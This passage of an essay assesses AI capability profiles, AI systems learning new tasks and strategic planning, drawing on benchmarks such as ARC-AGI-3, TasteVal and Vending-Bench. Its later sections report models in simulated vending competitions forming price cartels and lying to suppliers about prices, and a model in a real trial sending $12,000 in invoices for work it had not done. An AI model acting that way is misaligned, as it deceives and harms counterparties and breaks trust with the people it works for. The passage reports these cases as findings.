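A profile is only useful alongside a description of the work. Ideally, someone would rate real tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions, but few workplaces have a suitable collection of tasks, so Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees instead. They received 539 responses, 125 through partner companies and the rest online. They kept 410 after removing responses that were incomplete, were submitted too quickly, or came from people who showed a poor grasp of the capabilities in a quiz.

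Each person picked the five most important of 18 work activities, such as checking, analysing data or building rapport. For each activity they picked, they designed a "robot helper" by choosing the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. A capability's weight for an activity is the average number of points it received, counting zero for everyone who didn't choose it.

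The company and online groups produced similar weights, with an average correlation of 0.80 across activities. For coding, however, the correlation was just 0.23 and only about 20 people rated it, so a software firm would need to collect its own weights. Problem solving and decision making were at or near the top in every job, but warehouse and factory workers gave much more importance to checking than others did, as did hospitality and sales workers to building rapport.

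### One number from many, and three ways to get it

To score how well a system suits an activity, Prunty and colleagues combine its levels into a weighted average. They first convert each level back from the logarithmic scale, so that θ = *e*<sup>*c*</sup>, and then calculate

*S* = (Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> θ<sub>*k*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

where *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of the weight that goes to capability *k*. The number *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, and whoever uses the score has to choose it.

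The table gives a system's score, for different choices of *p*, on a task that depends equally on semantic memory and action planning. The system has the average levels of these skills, 5.59 and 1.99, which are about 268 and 7.3 on the original scale. The scores are converted back to logarithms.

| Rule | *p* | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 4.92 | A great strength can make up for almost any weakness |
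| Geometric mean | 0 | 3.79 | Doubling one ability makes up for halving the other |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2.66 | Weaknesses count for much more than strengths |
| Weakest link | −∞ | 1.99 | Only the weakest ability matters |

With the arithmetic mean, nearly the whole score comes from memory, and a system with no planning ability would still get 4.90. The mean might be acceptable for answering factual questions about a contract, where knowing more reduces the need to plan. It would be a poor rule for deciding the order in which to raise a dozen demands with a supplier, because more knowledge of contract law won't make up for a bad plan. The weakest-link rule is safer for that task.

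Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean as a neutral midpoint, but the formula they used to combine margins when estimating the profiles amounts to a harmonic mean. They therefore assume that a weak ability lowers performance more on a test question than in a job. They defend this by treating *p* as a preference about deployment rather than a measurement, and they leave the question of how abilities combine in real tasks to future work. Until that is known, it makes sense to calculate the score under at least two rules and to be wary of any task where the results differ as much as they do here.

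The choice of rule has little effect on which system ranks first. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for 17 of the 18 activities, all except admin, at every *p* from −2 to 2. The rule matters more for deciding whether to give a task to an AI system at all.

The scores are less helpful for dividing up a job than they might seem. Averaged over the six systems, they were highest for admin (3.47) and research (3.31) and lowest for long-term planning (2.50) and using physical tools (2.43). For Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, all 18 activities scored between about 4.1 and 4.6. Because the employees' weights differed so little between activities, the method distinguishes systems much better than tasks, whereas someone dividing up a job mainly needs to distinguish tasks. Interviews about individual duties may help. Prunty and colleagues tried this with a senior customer service employee, whose duties included informing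 customers of their rights and documenting conversations.

### Importance is not difficulty

The most serious limitation is that the score has no pass mark. Employees said how important each capability was, but not how much of it the work required. Planning might get half the points for scheduling both a team meeting and the construction of a hospital. A system would then get the same score for both tasks, even though it might do the first perfectly and the second badly. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the score as a way to find candidates for a trial, like an aptitude test before a probationary period.

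For the contract review, a firm could get closer to setting a pass mark by using the published rubrics to rate the level of planning, factual knowledge or other skills each step demands. It would then compare each rating with the system's level on the same dimension. If a step demands a level well above the system's, the lawyer should keep that step or the firm should test the system on it carefully, regardless of the system's average level.

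The profiles also can't show whether a person or an AI system is better at something, because nobody has yet given people the same questions. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving people selections from the rated questions, since no one could answer all 19,535. Published comparisons with "human level" are a weak substitute, because the result depends on which humans took the test and under what conditions. Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up or consult a colleague.

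Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fix the human side of the comparison by tying each level of demand to the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. On the scales of Zhou and colleagues, each step up should mean that one-tenth as many people succeed. Romero and colleagues checked this against human results from school tests such as PISA, reasoning tests and a large British health study. None of these samples represents the world's population, so they used language models to estimate how the whole population would have done.

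The steps were very unequal. By their estimates, one more level of "volume" (the amount of material to get through) cuts the number of people who succeed by a factor of about 32. The factor is about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge, while an extra level of comprehension makes almost no difference. These rubrics differ from those in the workplace study, but Prunty and colleagues also assume that a step has the same effect in every dimension. If that is wrong, semantic memory at 5.59 and planning at 1.99 are in different units, a bit like metres and feet, and their average is hard to interpret.

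Romero and colleagues' own numbers are shaky, though. They tested the language models by having them predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, such as younger people or women. The predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The subgroups' unadjusted TIMSS results had a correlation of about 0.83 with those of the whole group, and the language models' adjustments lowered it to around 0.5 to 0.7, which is a reason to doubt the estimates for the entire world.

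### The OECD's scales

For its AI Capability Indicators, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has its experts rate AI on five-level scales in nine domains. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of the abilities described at that level.

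The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places AI on five-level scales, at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and the combined scale of knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, manipulation of objects, robotic intelligence, and metacognition and critical thinking. The range is narrow partly because the experts who built the scales put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it couldn't at the upper ones. A rating of 3 doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability.

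These latest published ratings describe AI as it was in November 2024, when most of the systems that Prunty and colleagues tested did not yet exist. The OECD made updating them a priority for 2026, according to its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*. The 2 for problem solving should carry little weight in a decision made now, given how much planning improved between the weaker and stronger systems in the table above.

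Each rating is also for the best AI of any type in that domain, so the ratings together don't describe any one system. Creativity gets a 3 because of AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while the OECD's experts put language models at 2. Someone who read the table as a profile of a chatbot would overrate its creativity and might count the clumsiness of robot arms among its weaknesses.

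The two approaches agree that AI is stronger in knowledge and language than in planning or problem solving. They seem to disagree about social ability, which Prunty and colleagues found to be AI's second-strongest dimension but the OECD rated only a 2. Most of the difference comes from what they count as social ability. Prunty and colleagues tested whether systems could answer written questions about beliefs and feelings, while the OECD also looks for a body, a sense of identity and the ability to perceive people. The written test is more relevant to drafting a tactful email, and the OECD's broader definition is more relevant to calming an angry customer at a counter.

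The OECD's approach has a clear advantage in that it treats requirements as levels. Its technical material proposes that experts on a job judge which level each task requires, so that anyone can subtract the level AI has reached. This sets a minimum level for each task, which importance weights don't do, although the comparison still depends on the experts' judgement of both the level required and the level AI has reached.

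The OECD has since applied the idea to whole occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, calculates an AI Capability Gap for each one, and a smaller gap means that AI is closer to what the occupation requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives figures of 2.0 for production jobs, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal work and teaching, and 6.4 for community and social services. The OECD doesn't present these as forecasts of job losses, since costs, regulation and employers' choices also matter.

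A total gap, like a single benchmark score, is too broad to show how to divide up a particular job. The total gap of 5.8 for legal work covers everything from finding a clause to appearing before a judge. A lawyer reviewing a contract needs the gap for each step, in each domain that the step depends on.

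## Learning new tasks

A capability profile describes what an AI system can do when someone tests it, but the work keeps changing. Suppose a new law requires software suppliers to report security flaws to their customers within a day, so the company's contracts need a clause about it. The company has no standard wording for this clause and no past disputes to search. If only the lawyer can learn to review it, every unfamiliar case goes to the lawyer, and the AI system's share of the work grows only when its developer releases a better version. If the system can also learn on the job, the lawyer can teach it once and hand over the later cases.

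In Fulbright's model, a newcomer to a task may lack a task model, a problem-solving method, or both. A task model is knowledge of how to do a specific task, such as checking a reporting clause against the statute. A problem-solving method is a way of finding an answer, and it can be as general as averaging a list of numbers. Fulbright and Walters list learning a task and learning a problem-solving method as separate research problems. A system that has learned only the steps of a task can repeat them, but it gets stuck when a supplier proposes wording the steps don't cover, and the lawyer has to take the case back.

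### What remains after a lesson

Someone who learns a procedure on Monday still knows most of it on Tuesday. Whether an AI system does depends on how it learned.

| Way of learning | What remains afterwards | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction by a person (interactive task learning) | Steps, facts and events in the agent's long-term memory | The teacher's time |
| Examples in the prompt | Nothing after the conversation, unless somebody saves it | Reading the examples again every time |
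| Further training | Changes to the model itself | Examples, computing, and retesting old skills |
| Notes and stored procedures | Files that the system can reopen | Writing down the right things and finding them again |

In interactive task learning, a person explains a task, the agent tries it, and the two fill the gaps by question and answer, much as when training a new colleague. John Laird and his colleagues have developed the approach with Soar, a general design for intelligent agents that Allen Newell began and Laird now leads. As Fulbright describes it, Soar can acquire procedures, facts and memories of events, and it brings the relevant ones into a short-term working memory to make a decision. After a lesson on the reporting clause, such an agent could keep the steps of the check, the one-day deadline and a record of the lesson. But the lawyer has to explain the check as steps the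 agent can already do. An agent that can't open the statute, for example, can't follow an instruction to compare the clause with it.

Giving a language model examples in its prompt is quicker. The lawyer pastes in three clauses with comments and asks for comments on a fourth. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, so the model can use the examples only while they are in its prompt.

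An AI system may keep what it learns about a new task only briefly, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions. The testers' software deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the same model, with unchanged weights, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. A firm whose AI system seems slow to learn should first check what the surrounding software deletes.

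Further training changes a model's weights, so nobody has to teach it the same task again. Training can also work with very little data. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes work by Akyürek and colleagues, who obtained strong gains on visual puzzles by updating a model's weights during the test.

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same weights for everything it does, so adjusting them for reporting clauses can make it worse at handling liability clauses. Margondai and colleagues give this as one reason models in use don't keep learning as people do. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the damage, but the firm then has to keep those examples and retest skills unrelated to the new training. A puzzle solver can avoid the problem by training a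 temporary copy for each puzzle and deleting it afterwards, but this also deletes what the copy learned.

Many recent agents learn new tasks by keeping written notes, without changing the model's weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game's rules with a few moves at a time. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after the conversation exceeds the model's context limit. These agents scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

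Stored procedures can go out of date or be wrong from the start. An agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) had a stored plan of 42 moves for one game. Partway through, it ran twenty frames from the live game through its own model of the rules to check that the plan was still valid, then finished all six levels. A stored procedure for reviewing contracts needs the same kind of check because statutes can change after the procedure is written.

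### Remembering what happened

A saved rule usually omits the case it came from. Suppose the system's notes include "insist on the one-day deadline" because a supplier once accepted it. If that supplier accepted only because the deal was unusually large, the rule will work poorly for small deals, and nobody can tell this from the rule alone. Correcting it requires episodic memory, the memory of particular events.

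Fulbright noted that no artificial expert, including AlphaGo, yet used research on capturing experience. He sketched Lois, a companion for elderly people that would remember every interaction and learn from it.

Something close to this now exists for short tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won that year's prize for the best paper with a method that gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did, and lets it search that history with code. But a complete record doesn't guarantee learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested similar software built by Fox's team at Duke University. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that strategies people build around games they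 have seen don't carry over to new ones.

### Tests made of unfamiliar tasks

Most benchmarks can't separate learning from prior knowledge, because a model may have met similar questions in training. The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to separate the two. Each task in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning program in 2020 scored about 20%, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by training during the test.

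ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that take people about ten times as long. Scores have since risen far above the 2025 results of under 5% mentioned in the previous section. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, and Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25%.

Some of that progress may come from practice rather than learning on the spot. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, used ARC's number code for colours, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. ARC material was evidently in its training data. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, after which a new puzzle will be much like ones the model has already solved.

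ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of which are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and uses a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player must also work out what to aim for, which is part of strategic planning.

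The score depends on how many moves the player needs, including the moves spent exploring:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of moves the AI system made and *h* is the human baseline. If people need 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as a move. Beating the baseline earns only a little extra credit, and later levels carry more weight.

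To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play over the whole project. Ten people tried each game, with a single attempt each and the same information as the AI systems, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

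The foundation summed this up as humans solving 100% of the games while leading AI systems scored below 1%. momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that the 100% follows from how the foundation built the measure. The objection is largely right, because a game that eight out of ten people failed to finish would still count as solvable, and the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who didn't complete that level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so the gap at launch was real but smaller than the foundation's summary suggests.

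It also closed within months. The table shows scores for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, the software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Reported | System | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
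| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December figures from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the model wrote each game's rules as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state.

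According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them. I agree, at least for someone dividing work, who should care about the set-up the firm will run. But the column with the lower scores is informative too. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% with its reasoning preserved and 62.7% with its own notes, so the notes evidently left out much of what the model needed. If a firm's AI system starts each day with only the previous day's notes, the lower score is the better guide to how well it will learn.

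In September, it was still cheaper to have a person learn a task that would come up only once than to have an AI do it, though AI prices fall quickly. The AI run that scored 98.6% cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or $13 to $16 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### How much experience it takes

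Counting from the first move, GPT-6 Astra needs less experience than most people to learn a new game. If training also counts as experience, AI systems need more than people do. Margondai and colleagues report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Researchers have built systems that learn from about as many words as a child encounters, but these rarely match models trained on far more data.

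An AI system can make some progress in a narrow field with little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the puzzles in the first ARC set but only 7% of those in the harder second set.

The developer has already trained the system on billions of words, so what matters to a firm is how many of its own examples the system needs. For work that resembles the training data, three or four may be enough. When a task is far from anything people have written down, such as learning the unwritten habits of one regulator's office, the system has less to build on, and a person who has sat through that office's meetings has an advantage.

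Fulbright and Walters respond to worries about slow learning by arguing that once one system has learned something, every other system can obtain it. This argument can be persuasive. Suppose teaching the new clause takes an hour with a colleague and ten hours with an AI system. In a single office, teaching the colleague is faster. In a company with fifty offices, teaching one person in each takes fifty hours, while teaching the AI system still takes ten.

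But changed weights work only in copies of the same model. Notes are easier to share, although a model's notes to itself may mean little to anyone else. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces one that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". Lessons from one client's contracts may also contain that client's secrets. And a mistaken lesson is as easy to copy as a correct one, so all fifty offices would misread the clause in the same way, whereas fifty people would probably make different mistakes and notice some of each other's.

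Copying is also least useful for truly unusual disputes, which are the important cases here. Each happens only once, so nobody reuses the lesson, and only the time and resources needed to learn it the first time count.

### What is still open

AI systems can now learn a small, unfamiliar task by trial and error, in fewer moves than most people. This solves that part of Fulbright and Walters' research problem. The ARC-AGI-3 scores provide almost no evidence about building up skill over a long period, because each game is a fresh start and the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A system gets no credit for remembering earlier games or for using what it learned from them to play later ones better. An employee does both over years. An AI system that relies on further training risks forgetting what it learned before, and one that relies on notes has to search a collection that grows every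 week.

Another difficulty is that feedback outside games can be slow. A player can easily tell when a level is complete, but a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until a dispute three years later. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued that AI reasoning works well only where the model has enough knowledge of the field and receives exact feedback on its answers. Results on the games have since weakened the case for the first condition, because field knowledge doesn't help with them, but not for the second, because the games provide clear feedback. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called GPT-6 Astra impressive but expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, a guess that fits the foundation's argument.

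The least settled question is whether AI systems can learn new problem-solving methods, as opposed to new rules. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand is arguably a small method of its own. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

A firm can test whether its AI system has learned a new task. It can teach the system to handle a new kind of reporting clause, close the session, and return a week later with a fresh contract. The contract should include one reporting clause like those in the lesson, one with wording the lesson didn't cover, and a few ordinary liability clauses that the system handled well before. If the system fails on the first clause, it didn't keep the lesson. If it fails only on the second, it learned the steps it was shown but not how to adapt them, and a lawyer should keep the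 unusual cases. New mistakes on the liability clauses mean that the lesson harmed some of the system's existing skills.

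## Strategic planning

An AI system that has learned to review a reporting clause still can't judge whether the company should sign the contract. Suppose the company runs its warehouses on one supplier's software under a contract that ends in eighteen months. It could renew, move to a rival or build its own software. Strategic planning means choosing a goal for a period like this, finding a course of action and changing it as events unfold, while the outcome is uncertain and other people have their own plans.

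Fulbright and Walters separated "goal assessment" from strategic planning in their list of research problems. The distinction helps when dividing the work, since a system that is good at reaching a goal may be no use for deciding whether the goal is worth reaching.

### The parts of a strategy

| Part | Skills | In the supplier decision | How a colleague could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Evaluate, alter | Decide whether low cost matters more than independence from one supplier | Ask whether the directors recognise these as their priorities |
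| Generating plans | Create | Draft several ways to leave the supplier, with dates and staff | Look for impossible steps and missing options |
| Judging plans | Evaluate | Estimate the costs, the delays and the supplier's response | Compare the forecasts with what happens |
| Revising plans | Evaluate, create, sometimes alter | Respond when a competitor buys the rival supplier | Ask whether the change came in time and for a good reason |

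A revision can change a plan or the goal behind it. If the company moves its switch to a new supplier from March to June, it has changed only its plan. If it stays with the old supplier because reliable deliveries now matter more than savings, it has changed its goals. A manager might let an AI system make the first kind of change without asking but not the second, so they belong on separate lines of the list.

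Judging a plan also contains two jobs, forecasting what will happen and deciding how much each outcome matters. The textbook way to combine them is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Say that switching saves $400,000 if it goes smoothly and costs $600,000 if it fails. With a 70% chance of success, the expected gain is

0.7 × $400,000 − 0.3 × $600,000 = $100,000

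If the chance of success is 55%, the company should expect to lose $50,000, so a forecast that is 15 points too optimistic makes a bad plan look good. An AI system could estimate the probability, and the company could check the system's accuracy over many forecasts. But if a $600,000 loss would close the company, even a 70% chance may be too low, and the company can't decide that from the system's accuracy. The probability also depends on the supplier, who might respond to the plan by cutting its price or by no longer helping to transfer the data.

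### How machines plan

The board-game program AlphaZero plans by looking ahead. From the current position it tries a legal move, uses the rules to work out the resulting position, then does the same for the opponent's reply. A neural network estimates who is likely to win from each new position and which moves are worth exploring. The program follows many such lines, concentrating on the promising ones, then plays the move it has explored most. It trained by playing against itself, using the result of each game to correct the network's estimates. Fulbright and Walters note that it reached expert level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within hours. AlphaZero creates and evaluates lines of play, but it cannot change its goal of winning, which its designers fixed.

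Formal planners, an older kind of program, work from a written description in which a person lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. "Move the stock records", for example, might require "new system installed" and "staff trained". The program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. If the description is correct, the plan will work, but nobody can describe everything that might happen to a company in eighteen months.

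Language models don't need such a description, because they draft plans in ordinary words. An agent built on one can break a goal into smaller tasks, choose tools, inspect the results, find errors and change its plan, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains. But nothing guarantees that the steps are possible or in a workable order. A formal planner can check the parts of the draft that have firm rules, such as the staff rota for the weekend of the switch.

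The best language models now do well on written planning tests. In Prunty and colleagues' capability profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for action planning, and the next system scored 2.37. About a tenth of the questions behind the profiles came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks under fixed rules. But the planning in the questions was fairly easy. Of the questions that needed any planning, 89% were at level 1 or 2 on the six-level scale, and nearly all the rest were at level 3. The 4.25 therefore means that planning rarely limited the model's performance on this test, and it is weak evidence of how well the model would handle harder plans.

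### Why success at games did not carry over directly

AlphaZero's method depends on conditions that hold in board games but not in business. The rules determine the exact result of every move, and each game soon ends with a clear winner. Both players see the whole board, so an opponent can set traps but can't lie about where the pieces are. The program can also play millions of games, whereas a company can leave its supplier only once.

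*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses this last point to separate science from business, politics and war. An experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but nature isn't trying to mislead the scientist, while a rival company might be. Research is therefore a useful halfway case because it has no complete rulebook to search but also no opponent. Simulated and real businesses both have opponents, but a simulation keeps a clear score, while it may take years to learn whether a real business's strategy was any good.

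### Planning experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI systems can plan a series of experiments as well as expert researchers. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, so that good programmers would not look like better planners than they were. It was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

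Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and five days in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and first paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts tried each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

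The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours, to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the weaker attempt's final score. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert finished with after 40, its multiplier is 2. If the model's final score after 40 hours is one the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 0.25.

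Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, meaning it typically needed about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight or very large. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results.

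The experts were still better at judging whether a particular change had helped. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and often tested several changes at once, which makes it harder to tell which of them helped.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and it put none in the top class, for solutions with a component that doesn't exist in the literature. Of the experts' solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed one substantially, so none were in the top class either. The models' result is therefore not a strong argument for leaving the creative part to people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for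 people or models to invent anything.

Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it planned and coded as a single agent (0.80) as when it planned and handed the coding to a second copy (0.84). Separating planning from execution didn't noticeably harm the planning, but it nearly doubled the AI fees per attempt. A company that wants a person to plan and an AI system to execute, or the reverse, should similarly expect extra work in explaining and reporting.

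### Running a simulated business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The score is its final bank balance.

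| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

These figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, and newer models have come out since. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best result in the table. The estimate shows that the models earn far less than a good strategy could, but not that an ordinary shopkeeper would do better.

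The models rank differently on different planning tasks, which is a reason not to treat strategic planning as one ability. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier in TasteVal. Fable 5.1 also beat the experts on average, with a multiplier of about 1.7, though chance could explain its lead over them. Both made less money than the older Opus 5 as vending machine operators. Negotiating and maintaining a supply chain evidently require skills that choosing experiments doesn't, so a company shouldn't assume that the best research planner will also plan its purchasing well.

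Andon Labs also had models run competing machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one such test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its games and rejected it each time, but it sent false information to suppliers. It once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had.

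Making a false claim in a negotiation is a form of planning against another agent, and it can work. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged a discounted price, although it had been refused that discount, and the new supplier matched the price. Each model's instructions stated that Andon Labs would judge it solely on its final bank balance, which helps explain this behaviour. A real purchasing department has other goals, such as staying within the law and being able to deal with the same supplier next year, and somebody has to include them in the instructions.

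### Running a real one

Results with real money have been much worse. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible and left them alone for 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Almost every model was idle most of the time, and one paused itself for over 40 hours in a row.

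Andon Labs ran a more careful trial, which ended in early December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three of the newest models each came up with five businesses and received $1,000 for each, along with a bank account, payment software and web hosting. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within a day. All fifteen businesses lost money over the 77 hours.

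| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 found people who wanted what it sold, but only about 1.7% of those who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. Its highest-revenue business, which printed funeral programmes on the day of the order, brought in $338 but lost $503, more than any of the other fourteen businesses.

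These results don't establish that the models can't plan a business, since many sound businesses lose money in their first three days because advertising costs come before regular customers do. Ranking businesses by profit over 77 hours rewards a model for not trying. To judge the strategies, Andon Labs would need to let them run for months, preferably alongside businesses that people started with the same money and rules. The two trials do show that a model's skill at a simulation with a clear score isn't enough reason for a company to let it run a real business unsupervised.

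### Does strategy stay with people?

People who say strategy will remain a human job may have any of four reasons, and the evidence from late 2026 supports some much more than others.

AI systems' inability to plan is now the weakest reason for leaving strategic planning to people. On TasteVal's research problems, which have a clear score, the best model planned more efficiently than the best of several experts, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people to work out unfamiliar games. The remaining doubt is about choosing which problem to work on. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that people are still better at recognising which questions are important rather than merely solvable. That may be true, but TasteVal doesn't test it, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves.

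Unreliability over long runs used to be a strong reason to keep strategic planning with people. Margondai and colleagues report that every model in the first Vending-Bench, from 2025, had some runs that got stuck in a loop of failures and never recovered. They also cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32. Neither finding describes the best systems now. The leading models in Vending-Bench 2 keep working steadily through the simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts in TasteVal with a limit of 120 hours. But these successes were in simulations or on research problems. In a real business, some models sat idle within three days, so a company has reason to start with short assignments and check on them often.

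Missing feedback has held up best. Jaffe and Sherburn tested it by rewriting four of their problems so that the models no longer saw their scores or knew how the scoring worked. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, chance could explain the drops, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see the scores as they worked. Still, one would expect a drop, because models train on tasks that a program can mark, and nobody can mark a decision to change suppliers until years later.

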